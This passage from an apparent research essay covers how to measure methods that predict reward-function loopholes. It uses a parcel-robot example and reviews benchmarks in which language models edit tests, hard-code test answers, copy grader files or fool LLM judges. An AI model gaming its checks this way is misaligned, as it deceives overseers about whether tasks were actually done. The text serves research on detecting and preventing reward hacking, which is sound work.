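Confirming exploits by hand takes a lot of time. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) ran five algorithms in 15 environments, with ten seeds each. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and agreed well (a kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but labelling the rest would have been impractical. Researchers can at least check a sample of the unflagged runs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, and found three false alarms among the flagged runs and no missed exploits among the unflagged ones.

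Running the agent's work is sometimes more reliable than reading it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write software patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the fault. The model appeared to succeed on 14 tasks, but on three of them only the correct fix passed.

For the tracing step, researchers can follow *BenchShield* (2026) and record the first condition in the environment that the agent later exploits. *BenchShield* found 419 separate exploits in 314 runs, and 80 of the runs contained more than one, so a single label per run would have hidden some of them. Researchers can check a diagnosis by repairing the supposed defect and training again. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that judged them. After the researchers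 added a style check, the exploit did not return in later runs.

### Nine flawed reward functions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) took several of these steps in an early experiment, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, Covid restrictions, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents separately on a true reward. Depending on the setting, their largest models had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

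For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let a car join the highway from a slip road, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, so the average rose, but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

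If Pan and colleagues had trained only small models, this exploit would not have appeared, and a team that predicted it would have seemed wrong. Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where agents exploited the proxy. A designer therefore can't rule out an exploit just because the two rewards usually agree.

The insulin case shows why researchers have to define the intended outcome before training. Larger models lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's costs, though many doctors would call it a success.

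The experiment is an imperfect model for a trial because the researchers designed the flaws themselves and nobody tried to predict the exploits beforehand. Four of the nine proxies also did not lower the true reward at any agent size tested, though larger agents might have found a way to exploit them.

### Weak and strong agents find different exploits

The traffic exploit needed a capable agent, but other exploits help only a weak one. The guide-word table included one of these, emptying the queue to end the episode early. If the parcel robot can sweep the whole queue off the belt in 10 steps, it gets a return of −1. A competent robot has no reason to do this because it gets 150 by delivering parcels. A weak robot that delivers only three parcels in 500 steps gets 30 − 50 = −20, so it does better by sweeping.

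The robot should deliver rather than sweep only if it can deliver at least five parcels in 500 steps. Five parcels give a return of 0, while four give −10. A robot that learns early in training to sweep may never reach five, because its episodes then end after 10 steps and give it little practice at delivering.

Once the designer has stopped the waving, a competent robot can still gain by dropping parcels beside the scanner to save 5 steps per trip.

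| Robot | Delivering | Sweeping | Dropping parcels by the scanner | Exploit that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −20 | −1 | −20 | Sweeping |
| Competent | 150 | −1 | 200 | Dropping parcels |

The weak robot gains nothing by dropping parcels, because saving 5 steps on each slow trip doesn't leave time for a fourth trip. A researcher who trained only competent robots would omit sweeping from the reference list, and one who trained only weak robots would omit dropping parcels. Either researcher would mark down a team for a correct prediction. The list therefore needs exploits found by agents ranging from well below to well above the capability the designer expects.

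In Rajan's tests, the number of coding tasks in which a language model found exploits depended on the model and the number of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 of 49 tasks (22 per cent). With the same instructions, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs. Together, those runs found exploits in 35 tasks, so each run missed about a fifth of them.

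More capable models don't always use more loopholes. Gabor and colleagues found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. A loophole that a model notices but doesn't use won't appear in the reference list. Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on ordinary tasks used more on harder versions, so researchers should include hard tasks. They could also tell some agents to look for exploits, as Bercovich and colleagues did in more than 40,000 trials.

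### What current benchmarks record

Several recent projects have collected exploits from language models, so researchers might not need to train their own agents. Most of these projects were built to measure how often models cheat rather than to list every way to cheat.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the instructions. In one task, the altered test expects the answer 3 where the correct answer is 2. A solution that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass is an exploit and needs no further confirmation. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in a set that required changes to real software, but only 2.9 per cent in a set of short programming problems.

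Zhong and colleagues found that models edited the tests, changed how the program decides whether two values are equal, recorded earlier calls so they could return different outputs for the same input, or wrote special cases for the tests. OpenAI's models used all four strategies regularly, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, so a reference list built from Claude models alone would be much shorter. Even the full list would be a poor way to compare enumeration methods, because the researchers planted the same kind of defect in every task and a team would only have to notice that a test was wrong.

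*EvilGenie* has a similar limitation. Its 154 hard problems give agents nearly the same opportunities to cheat, since they can read and edit the test files in each. OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to the tests into its code on 0.7 per cent of the clear problems and 44 per cent of nine ambiguous ones, where the tests could reject a correct answer. We can learn a lot from these figures about what provokes cheating, but they add few new loopholes to a list.

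Unplanned loopholes would make a more realistic reference list. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

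METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. They are a strong reason to decide what counts as an exploit before looking at the results of a trial of listing methods. METR's definition is a sensible starting point because it covers both the use of bugs and strategies that the task forbids. But METR gives the two exploits as examples and doesn't list the rest. Its MALT dataset, which Quan and colleagues include in their collection, could be more useful because it contains labelled transcripts of both spontaneous and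 prompted behaviour.

The loopholes in Thaman's benchmark fall between planted and natural ones. Its realistic tasks contain tempting shortcuts, and logs record which shortcuts the models take. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large file for certain records. Instead it found a file meant for the grading program and copied the answers. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent.

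Other researchers plant loopholes that a program can detect. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added hidden solutions and faulty code to text-based games, along with files for spying on or manipulating an opponent. They know exactly what they planted, so a list of these loopholes would allow an exact measure of recall for them. It couldn't be used to measure precision, because a team might also find real loopholes that nobody planted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to a revised version of 89 computing tasks, chosen partly because it contains fewer unknown exploits. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants three kinds of shortcut in data-analysis tasks and states that it doesn't try to list every possible failure.

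| Source | Origin of the loopholes | Value as a reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Planted contradictions | Low, since the defect is always similar |
| Gabor and colleagues | Exposed test files | Low, since most tasks allow the same exploits |
| METR | Mostly unplanned flaws | Potentially high, but the June report gives only examples |
| Thaman | Shortcuts built into realistic tasks | Moderate, with good logs |
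| Roth and colleagues | Planted files and bugs | Good for recall of planted loopholes only |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Unplanned flaws in 331 tasks | High, except that the exploits are public |
| Rajan | Unplanned flaws in existing tests | High, but for a small number of tasks |

The last two are the best candidates, because a team would have to study each task to predict its exploits. But both come from finished models told to cheat, and an agent trained on the same tests might learn different exploits.

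### Loopholes that training leaves unused

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, came closest to the full proposal because they recorded predictions before training and then checked which exploits appeared. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second model judging its answers. Some judges accept nonsense, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", as correct. They tracked 14 such patterns.

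The predictions came from multiplying how often the model produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it, rather than from a team of reviewers. Suppose the judge accepts pattern A 90 per cent of the time and pattern B 60 per cent, but the model writes A in 1 per cent of its answers and B in 3 per cent. Among the 256 answers in a training step, A earns a reward about 2.3 times and B about 4.6 times, so training should reinforce B first.

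Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest product took hold first, as the formula predicted. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have picked the right pattern in only six. The study covers one small model and patterns that were already known, but it suggests that researchers can partly predict which loopholes training will reach.

It also shows how short a list from training can be. The 12 runs produced only 14 cases of a pattern taking hold, and in the 24 runs with the main set of judges, only 4 of the 14 patterns ever took hold. In nine other cases, a pattern was common enough and accepted often enough to have taken hold, but lost to a stronger one in the same run. A reviewer who named one of these losing patterns would have been right about the judge, but the finding would count as a false alarm when checked against the reference list.

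The same would happen with the parcel robot. Under the original reward function, waving one parcel returns 1,200 and dropping parcels beside the scanner returns 200. An agent that has learned to wave would earn less by dropping parcels, so the second loophole stays hidden until somebody removes the first.

Researchers can uncover more loopholes by blocking each exploit and training again. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, another took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also recommends repeated searches, because models found varied exploits within the same task and blocking one can leave others open. According to Rajan, this cycle of search and repair cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking one benchmark from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent, so some loopholes remained.

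The difficulty of the training problems also affects which exploits appear on the list. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, even though the judges made the same mistakes on easy ones. Few honest answers to hard problems earn a reward, so a fake answer that the judge accepts stands out from the other attempts and changes the model more.

Agents also can't find a loophole that depends on something missing from the training environment. If every simulated box has a single barcode, no agent will exploit old labels on reused boxes, but a warehouse worker who predicted that exploit would still be right about the real warehouse.

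### Simulator bugs and published exploits

Some exploits use bugs in the environment instead of defects in the reward function. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. It seems harsh to blame a team for missing this bug if it saw only the reward function.

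Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from environment bugs by what a designer would usually change to fix them, the reward or the simulator. They admit the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together. A practical test is whether the exploit would still work in a correct simulator. Waving a parcel would still work, but pushing it through a solid wall would not. Researchers can then report recall separately for each kind, and should give every team access to the simulator if they plan to score environment bugs.

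Published exploits cause a different problem, because anyone who has read about the CoastRunners boat has an advantage on a similar reward function, whichever method they use. Language models may have been trained on the same accounts, and Bercovich and colleagues have released complete records of their exploits. A model that reproduces a published exploit from its training data might appear to have predicted it.

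The agents that build the reference list can be contaminated as well. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which hacking examples made up about 1 per cent of a model's training data, and the behaviour reappeared during reinforcement learning. A model that has already seen an exploit may reach it much sooner than an agent that must find it by trial and error. Researchers can reduce both problems by writing new environments and keeping them private until the trial is over. Changing the names in an old environment isn't enough, because a rewarded target that reappears is still recognisable when it is renamed a parcel.

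### Testing the findings that no agent matched

Because training can miss loopholes, researchers should test a finding before they call it false. For many findings, the quickest test is to build a demonstration by hand, like the hopping and rocking humanoids, and compare its return and deliveries with those from doing the task as intended. To test the warning about old labels, researchers could add boxes with two barcodes to the simulator and program the robot to turn the boxes around.

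If the behaviour is too hard to program, researchers can use directed training. They might start the robot beside the scanner with a parcel in its gripper, or show it a few examples of the behaviour, and then train it on the unchanged reward. Lyu and colleagues similarly added examples to their model's earlier training, because it almost never produced the 14 patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers). In six runs, they added only two patterns, which made up between 3 and 3.8 per cent of the examples, and one of the two took hold every time.

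A successful directed test shows that the reward function rewards the exploit and that training will preserve it, but not that an agent would have discovered it without help. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the agent may have needed more time or a better starting point. Researchers should put the same effort into testing every unmatched finding and mark the doubtful ones as undecided. They can reject a finding more confidently when a calculation shows that it earns less reward than doing the task as intended, but they have to do this calculation for weak agents too. For example, sweeping the queue is a real exploit for a robot that can deliver only three parcels, even though it looks like a false alarm for more capable robots.

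Directed tests can change which team ranks higher. Suppose agents find six loopholes, and two teams have each submitted 15 different findings. The tests then confirm six more loopholes, each of which only one team had listed.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-found loopholes that the team listed | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Further findings that directed tests confirm | 1 | 5 |
| Recall before the tests | 67% | 50% |
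| Recall after the tests | 42% | 67% |
| Precision before the tests | 27% | 20% |
| Precision after the tests | 33% | 53% |

Team A was better at predicting what these agents would do, but Team B found more real loopholes. The longer reference list favours Team B, since five of its 12 entries are there only because Team B suggested them. Researchers should therefore publish recall against both the list of exploits the agents found and the longer list. A designer about to train similar agents would care more about recall against the agents' exploits, while one who expects to train stronger agents later would care more about recall against the longer list.

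## Counting, merging and weighting findings

The ranking of two teams can depend on which loopholes are on the reference list. It can also depend on how researchers count. MacGregor's comparison of HAZOP and PFFM at the coking unit gives three quite different results from the same worksheets:

| What counts | HAZOP | PFFM | HAZOP as a share of PFFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 688 | 1,470 | 47% |
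| Only entries that the other method lacks | 95 | 1,024 | 9% |
| Every entry, with shared causes counted once | 541 | 1,470 | 37% |

MacGregor reports the first two percentages, and the third follows from the other numbers. If 95 of HAZOP's entries had no match, the other 593 did, but only 446 of PFFM's entries had a match. Some causes therefore had several entries in HAZOP. For example, high temperature in the air coolers had six entries in HAZOP and two in PFFM.

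The 9 per cent figure leaves out shared causes, which always makes the shorter list look worse. Suppose one team finds 50 loopholes, another finds 60, and 45 are on both lists. The first team found 83 per cent as many as the second. Without the shared loopholes, the counts are 5 and 15, and the figure falls to 33 per cent.

### Hits and false alarms

Usability researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s. *Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) reviewed five influential experiments that compared ways of finding usability problems. Four of the five counted the problems each method named. Such a count includes false alarms as well as hits and ignores misses, so the method that names the most potential problems appears best.

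Gray and Salzman describe two experiments by Bailey and colleagues that show how misleading a count of problems can be. Specialists had reviewed a test system called MANTEL against a short list of design principles and named 29 problems. Bailey and colleagues built one version with all 29 fixed and another with only two repairs, chosen after watching five people use the original. Users did equally well with both versions, although a count would have put the specialists far ahead. In the second experiment, with a graphical version of MANTEL, fixing all 43 problems that a review had named again brought no more improvement than fixing two. The experimenters measured only how long people took to finish their tasks, so some of the other repairs may have helped in ways they didn't record.

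Nielsen, who helped develop this kind of review, defended the specialists. He reported that user tests had confirmed 17 of 40 problems from another review, but argued that the other 23 were still real because the test users were not the kind who would run into them. The same dispute arises when a team predicts a loophole that no trained agent uses.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises a related problem for red teaming, in which people or programs attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. According to the paper, researchers now routinely use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. If two studies use different models as judges, a higher success rate may only mean that one judge was more lenient.

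### Thoroughness, validity and reliability

Hartson, Andre and Williges (2003), in *Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods*, wanted to help practitioners tell which of the many usability methods work best. Their measures include thoroughness, validity and reliability. The first two are the same as recall and precision:

| Measure | Definition | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Real problems found, divided by real problems that exist | Recall |
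| Validity | Real problems found, divided by everything the method listed | Precision |
| Reliability | How consistent the results are when different people use the method | None, though overlap is close |

Measuring thoroughness and validity requires a list of real problems. Researchers who don't have one sometimes use the combined findings of all the methods instead. Every finding then counts as real, so every method scores 100 per cent for validity. A team could also raise its own thoroughness score and lower the other teams' scores by adding false findings.

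Usability researchers sometimes multiply thoroughness by validity to get a single effectiveness score. Suppose the parcel robot has 20 loopholes. Team A lists 80 findings, of which 16 are real, and team B lists 16, of which 8 are real.

| Team | Recall | Precision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Team B has the higher product of recall and precision, but a designer may still prefer team A's list. If each finding takes five minutes to check, the 64 extra findings on team A's list take 320 minutes and reveal eight more loopholes, or 40 minutes per additional loophole. That time is well spent if an exploit would ruin three days of training. A designer can't weigh this tradeoff from the product alone, so researchers should report recall and precision separately, along with the time it took to check the findings.

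One formula for reliability divides the standard deviation of the number of real problems each person found by the mean, then subtracts the result from 1. If three reviewers find 8, 10 and 12 loopholes, the standard deviation is 2, the mean is 10 and reliability is 0.8. For reward loopholes, the overlap between reviewers' findings is much more informative than this score, because the formula uses only the totals. Three reviewers who each found ten completely different loopholes would score a perfect 1.

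### When two findings are the same

Researchers must decide which findings describe the same loophole before they can calculate recall or overlap. A reasonable rule is to count two findings as one if a single repair to the reward function closes both. This ties the count to the number of repairs a designer has to make.

The table lists five findings about the parcel robot, at different levels of detail, and shows whether two familiar repairs would close them. The first repair rewards only the first read of each barcode. The second adds a weight plate so that the robot earns reward only for parcels it has released in the bay.

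| Finding | Does the first-read rule close it? | Does the weight plate close it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot waves one parcel at the scanner | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The robot takes delivered parcels out, scans them and puts them back | Yes | No |
| 3. One barcode can earn reward many times | Yes | No |
| 4. The robot scans a parcel and drops it on the floor | No | Yes |
| 5. The reward is for reads, not deliveries | No | No |

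Treating findings as the same loophole whenever one repair closes them can produce inconsistent groups. The first-read rule closes findings 1, 2 and 3, so those three would count as one loophole. The weight plate closes findings 1 and 4, so those two would also count as one. Findings 2 and 4 would then each be the same loophole as finding 1, even though no single repair closes both 2 and 4.

Researchers can avoid this contradiction by listing repairs, each as small as possible, and assigning every finding to the smallest one that closes it. The first-read rule changes only a line of code, while the weight plate needs new hardware, so finding 1 belongs with findings 2 and 3. Choosing the smallest repair also keeps researchers from merging everything, since a large repair, such as replacing the whole reward function with a person who watches the robot, might close all five findings.

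Finding 5 is correct, but it is harder to classify because it describes a family of loopholes. It needs both repairs, and even those wouldn't stop the robot from collecting two rewards for a reused box with two labels.

How researchers treat a broad finding can decide which team wins. Suppose team A submits findings 1, 2 and 3, and team B submits findings 4 and 5.

| Counting rule | Team A | Team B |
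|---|---|---|
| Count every finding | 3 | 2 |
| Merge by repair and ignore broad findings | 1 | 1 |
| Merge by repair and credit a broad finding with every loophole it covers on the list of five | 1 | 2 |

The last rule is too generous, because a team could write "the reward may not match what the designer wants" and claim every loophole. A fairer rule would credit a broad finding only with the repairs that its wording would lead a designer to make. "The reward is for reads, not deliveries" would probably lead to the weight plate, but not necessarily to the first-read rule. Team B would then have one loophole, since finding 4 already covers the weight plate.

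Sorting findings into categories has a similar effect to crediting broad findings. Gray and Salzman cite a case study by John and Mashyna of a usability method called a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators step through a task and predict where users will have trouble. The walkthrough predicted 18 problems that user tests could have revealed, and the tests revealed 37 that it could have predicted. Only two problems were in both sets. John argues that grouping specific problems into types makes the methods appear to agree much more than they do. Two parcel-robot teams that both listed "scanner problems" would appear to agree, even if one meant bad labels and the other meant dropped parcels.

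### Blind double coding

People disagree about which findings match even when they have a rule for matching them. At the warfarin clinic, SWIFT's "Patient is unaware of invite" corresponded to two HFMEA risks, one for invitations from the hospital and one for those from the community clinics. Potts and colleagues counted this as one matched risk on the SWIFT list and two on the HFMEA list. In another case, three HFMEA risks about documentation corresponded to two SWIFT risks, but one of the three was broader than either, so the researchers called it a partial match.

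The two coders' first judgments had a kappa of 0.48. The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose each coder finds a match for 30 per cent of the risks. If they decided at random at that rate, they would both choose "match" for 9 per cent of the risks and "no match" for 49 per cent, so they would agree on 58 per cent. If they actually agree on 78 per cent, kappa is 20/42, or 0.48. Even with this seemingly respectable kappa, the coders would disagree on 29 risks if the lists contained 133 in total.

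Potts and colleagues' coders had observed both workshops, so they presumably knew which method had produced each risk. Gray and Salzman recommend using several raters who are not the experimenters and ideally don't know the method or the participants. The raters should see the findings in random order, and the researchers should report a measure of agreement such as kappa. Gray and Salzman also warn against using one method's categories to classify another method's findings, because people tend to find what they look for.

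The wording of a reward loophole can reveal which method found it. "MORE scan events than parcels" obviously comes from a guide-word team, and "missing feedback about release" from an STPA team. Before coding starts, a separate person should rewrite the findings in plain language, such as "the scanner reads one parcel several times". The rewriter may accidentally improve a vague finding, so each team should confirm that the new wording keeps the original meaning. Two coders can then assign every finding to a repair, and a third person can settle their disagreements. It is best to publish the kappa from before the coders discuss their disagreements, because discussion inflates agreement.

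### Estimating how many loopholes remain

Once researchers know which findings match, they can use the overlap to estimate how many loopholes both teams missed, a technique called capture–recapture. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that it began as a way to count wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go. They then catch a second group and count how many are marked.

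Suppose one team finds 10 loopholes in the parcel robot's reward function, and a second team finds 8, including 4 of the first team's 10. The second team's recall is therefore about 40 per cent. If its 8 loopholes are 40 per cent of the total, there must be about 20.

In symbols, the estimate is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of loopholes on both. It tends to be too high when the numbers are small, and it breaks down completely when m is zero. Chapman's version is usually better:

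N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

This gives 18.8 for the same two teams. It always produces an estimate, even when the estimate is of little use. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to two reviews, one that found 12 defects and one that found none. The estimate is 12, which implies that no defects remain to be found, but the empty review provides no information about what the other review missed.

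Potts and colleagues' estimate of 190 risks at the warfarin service comes from Chapman's formula, with partial matches counted as half. SWIFT's list then has 22.5 matches and HFMEA's has 23, and the average, 22.75, gives the published figure. The same formula gives very different answers if partial matches count as nothing or as full matches:

| Value of a partial match | Average number of matches | Different risks found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
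|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5 | 116.5 | 258 | 141 |
| Half | 22.75 | 110.25 | 190 | 79 |
| Full | 29 | 104 | 150 | 46 |

The estimated number of missed risks varies threefold depending on how the researchers treat about a dozen doubtful matches on each list. Potts and colleagues' choice of a half is a sensible compromise, but the data don't support it over a third or two thirds.

The formula also depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail for reward loopholes:

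- The reward function and its environment stay the same between reviews.
- Every finding is real. False alarms rarely match, so they make the estimate too high.
- The coders match the findings correctly.
- The teams work independently. If they share ideas, they overlap more and the estimate is too low.
- All the loopholes are equally easy to find, or at least the ones that are easy for one team are no easier than the rest for the other.

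The last assumption is almost certainly false. Suppose 10 of the parcel robot's 20 loopholes are obvious and 10 are obscure. Each of two teams has an 80 per cent chance of finding each obvious loophole and a 20 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 10 loopholes, 6.8 of which the other team also finds. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 14.5. Together the teams find 13.2, so the designer would conclude that only about one loophole is left, when there are nearly seven.

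If each team also listed 10 false alarms that the other team didn't, the estimate would rise from 14.5 to about 56. Researchers should therefore remove false alarms before using the formula. Potts and colleagues had no independent way to confirm the clinic's risks, and the same facilitators ran both sessions, so their estimate could be too high or too low.

Teams' findings can also overlap too little. If one team studies only the reward formula and the other only the simulator, they may find almost none of the same loopholes, and the estimate of undiscovered loopholes will be huge.

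An error in the total number of risks matters less when comparing two methods, because it doesn't change the ratio of their recalls. SWIFT's estimated recall is 32 per cent if there are 190 risks and 24 per cent if there are 258, while HFMEA's is 38 or 28 per cent, but the ratio is 61 to 72 either way. A researcher can therefore rank the methods without knowing the total, though a designer deciding whether to pay for another review still needs it.

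### Estimates from several reviewers

Two lists provide very little information. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. With that many, researchers can use an estimator called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

N = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of different loopholes that the reviewers found, f₁ is the number that exactly one reviewer found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If many loopholes have only one finder, there are probably others that nobody has found. Suppose four reviewers find 14 loopholes between them, of which 6 have one finder and 4 have two. The estimate is 14 + 36/8, or 18.5. A variant called Chao2, for lists that record only which reviewers found each loophole, multiplies the added part by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of reviewers. In this example,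 it gives 17.4.

Chao's estimators allow for some loopholes being harder to find than others, but the result is then best read as a minimum. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture–recapture models into four types, according to whether bugs differ in how easy they are to find and whether testers differ in ability. It lists three estimators as the most studied and most effective in software engineering, and two of them are Chao's.

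These estimators are also unreliable when reviewers' findings are correlated. Suppose all four people read the same checklist first. They find 12 loopholes, but most come from the checklist, so 8 are found by three or four people, 2 by two people and 2 by only one. Chao1 then estimates a total of 12 + 4/4, or 13, which is reassuringly close to the number found only because the reviewers all looked in the same places.

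Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If each reviewer takes one element of the reward function, nearly every loophole will have only one finder. With 12 such loopholes and 1 that two people found, Chao1 gives 13 + 144/2, or 85. A designer therefore has to choose between separate jobs, which probably find more loopholes, and overlapping ones, which make it possible to estimate how many remain. Either way, reviewers should keep separate lists, because nobody can use these methods once the lists have been merged without a record of who found what.

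### Four ways to weight a loophole

So far, each real loophole has counted equally. Researchers can instead give more weight to the loopholes that matter most. Weighted recall is the total weight of the loopholes a team found, divided by the total weight of all loopholes on the reference list.

The table below covers five of the parcel robot's loopholes. The extra reward is how much more the exploit earns per episode than honest delivery, and the harm is the drop in parcels delivered. The last column gives invented figures for how many of 20 training runs had an agent use the exploit at least once.

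| Loophole | Found by | Extra reward | Fewer parcels delivered | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping parcels beside the scanner | Method A | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Turning the scanner to face the queue | Method A | 300 | 20 | 1 |
| Scanning both labels on reused boxes | Method A | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| Waving one parcel | Method B | 1,050 | 20 | 18 |
| Leaving behind parcels with bad labels | Method B | 20 | 0 | 6 |

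The winner changes with the weights:

| Weighting | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 2 | A |
| Reward gained | 510 | 1,070 | B |
| Harm to the intended outcome | 42 | 20 | A |
| Ease of discovery in training | 8 | 24 | B |

Equal weights need no further judgment, which makes them hard to manipulate. But they treat a trivial loophole the same as one that stops all deliveries.

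Weighting by reward is useful because designers can often calculate the reward, and because training tends to favour exploits that yield more of it. However, one exploit can easily decide the result. Waving, for example, accounts for 98 per cent of method B's score.

Weighting by harm comes closest to what the designer cares about, but the result depends on how harm is measured. If harm is measured by counting delivered parcels, the robot that leaves badly labelled parcels behind scores zero because it still delivers 20, even though some customers never get theirs. The count would also give no weight to a robot that runs into people. The designer has to decide how to compare an injury with a missing parcel, because no experiment can settle that.

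Weighting by ease of discovery favours loopholes that agents are likely to use. The test agents have to resemble the ones the designer plans to train, because weak and strong agents find different exploits. A more basic problem is that an exploit found in 18 of 20 runs gets a high weight, even though the designer would probably have noticed it in the first run if somebody was counting parcels. A team that predicts a rare exploit may save the designer from a much worse surprise.

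A designer who knows a loophole's harm and its chance of discovery can reasonably multiply the two. A run with dropped parcels loses 20 of them, and this occurs in a quarter of runs, so the loophole's expected harm is 5 parcels per run. The expected harms of method A's three loopholes add up to 6.2 parcels, and those of method B's two add up to 18, so method B scores higher.

Adding up the harms is still questionable, because the loopholes interact. If the designer repairs only what method A found, the robot waves one parcel and delivers nothing. If the designer repairs only what method B found, the robot can turn the scanner round and still deliver nothing. Repairing both lists would get all 20 parcels delivered if there were no other loopholes. Researchers could measure the effect of a team's list directly by repairing everything on it, training the robot again and counting the parcels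 delivered. But both teams would score zero here, so the researchers would still need some kind of weighting to tell them apart.

No weighting is clearly right, so researchers should choose one before they see the results and also report the others. The choice hardly matters if one method wins under all four, but when the ranking reverses, as it does here, they should report the reversal.

### The trouble with risk priority numbers

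To weight failures in FMEA, the team scores each one, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, probability and detectability, which concerns how likely people are to notice the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

These scores are ordinal, which means they only put the categories in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores is therefore different from multiplying harm by the chance of discovery, and as Shebl and colleagues explain, the result has no clear meaning.

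The ranking can therefore depend on arbitrary labels. Suppose a team scores two of the parcel robot's problems, both with a detectability of 5:

| Problem | Severity | Probability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a person | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| Robot leaves behind parcels with bad labels | 3 | 6 | 90 |

Suppose the team had labelled the category for injuries 10 instead of 8, with nothing else ranked between those two values. The order of severity would be the same, but the collision would now score 100 and come first, even though nobody had learned anything new about the robot.

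Shebl and colleagues summarise other flaws that Bowles identified. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so a single step in one score can change the number by 100. Very different failures can also get the same number, since 60, 72 and 120 can each be reached in 24 ways.

A small change in one score can also have very uneven effects. A failure with a severity of 3 and scores of 8 for both probability and detectability gets 192, as does one with a severity of 8, a probability of 3 and a detectability of 8. Raising each severity by one point increases the first result to 256 but the second only to 216. A team that disagreed about a single point could easily rank the two failures in the wrong order.

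The scores may also be inaccurate. When Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic teams' scores with reported incidents, they found no significant correlation for either severity or probability. The teams rated most failures between 5 and 7 for severity, while staff had reported the corresponding incidents as causing no harm or minor harm. The teams may have imagined the worst outcome, but the incident database is also an imperfect benchmark.

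The HFMEA team at the warfarin clinic used a colour-coded matrix instead. A likely failure with catastrophic effects was red, and a rare one with moderate effects was yellow. A matrix avoids multiplying ordinal scores, but somebody still has to decide whether a rare catastrophe is worse than a frequent nuisance. The designer can see that decision in the table and challenge it.

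## Language models and people as enumerators

In the trials of HAZOP, SWIFT and software inspection, findings were slow to produce because a person had to think of each one. A language model can write hundreds in a few minutes, which weakens one of the main complaints about guide words. For example, a model can work through all 726 combinations of guide words for the pairs of elements in the parcel robot's reward function, which no team would do.

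The work then shifts to whoever checks the findings. If the model returned one finding for each combination, checking them at five minutes each would take about 60 hours. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes a similar problem. The researchers used language models to help analyse a simple chatbot app, and had to deal with hundreds of possible losses and thousands of hazards, some far-fetched and others worth addressing.

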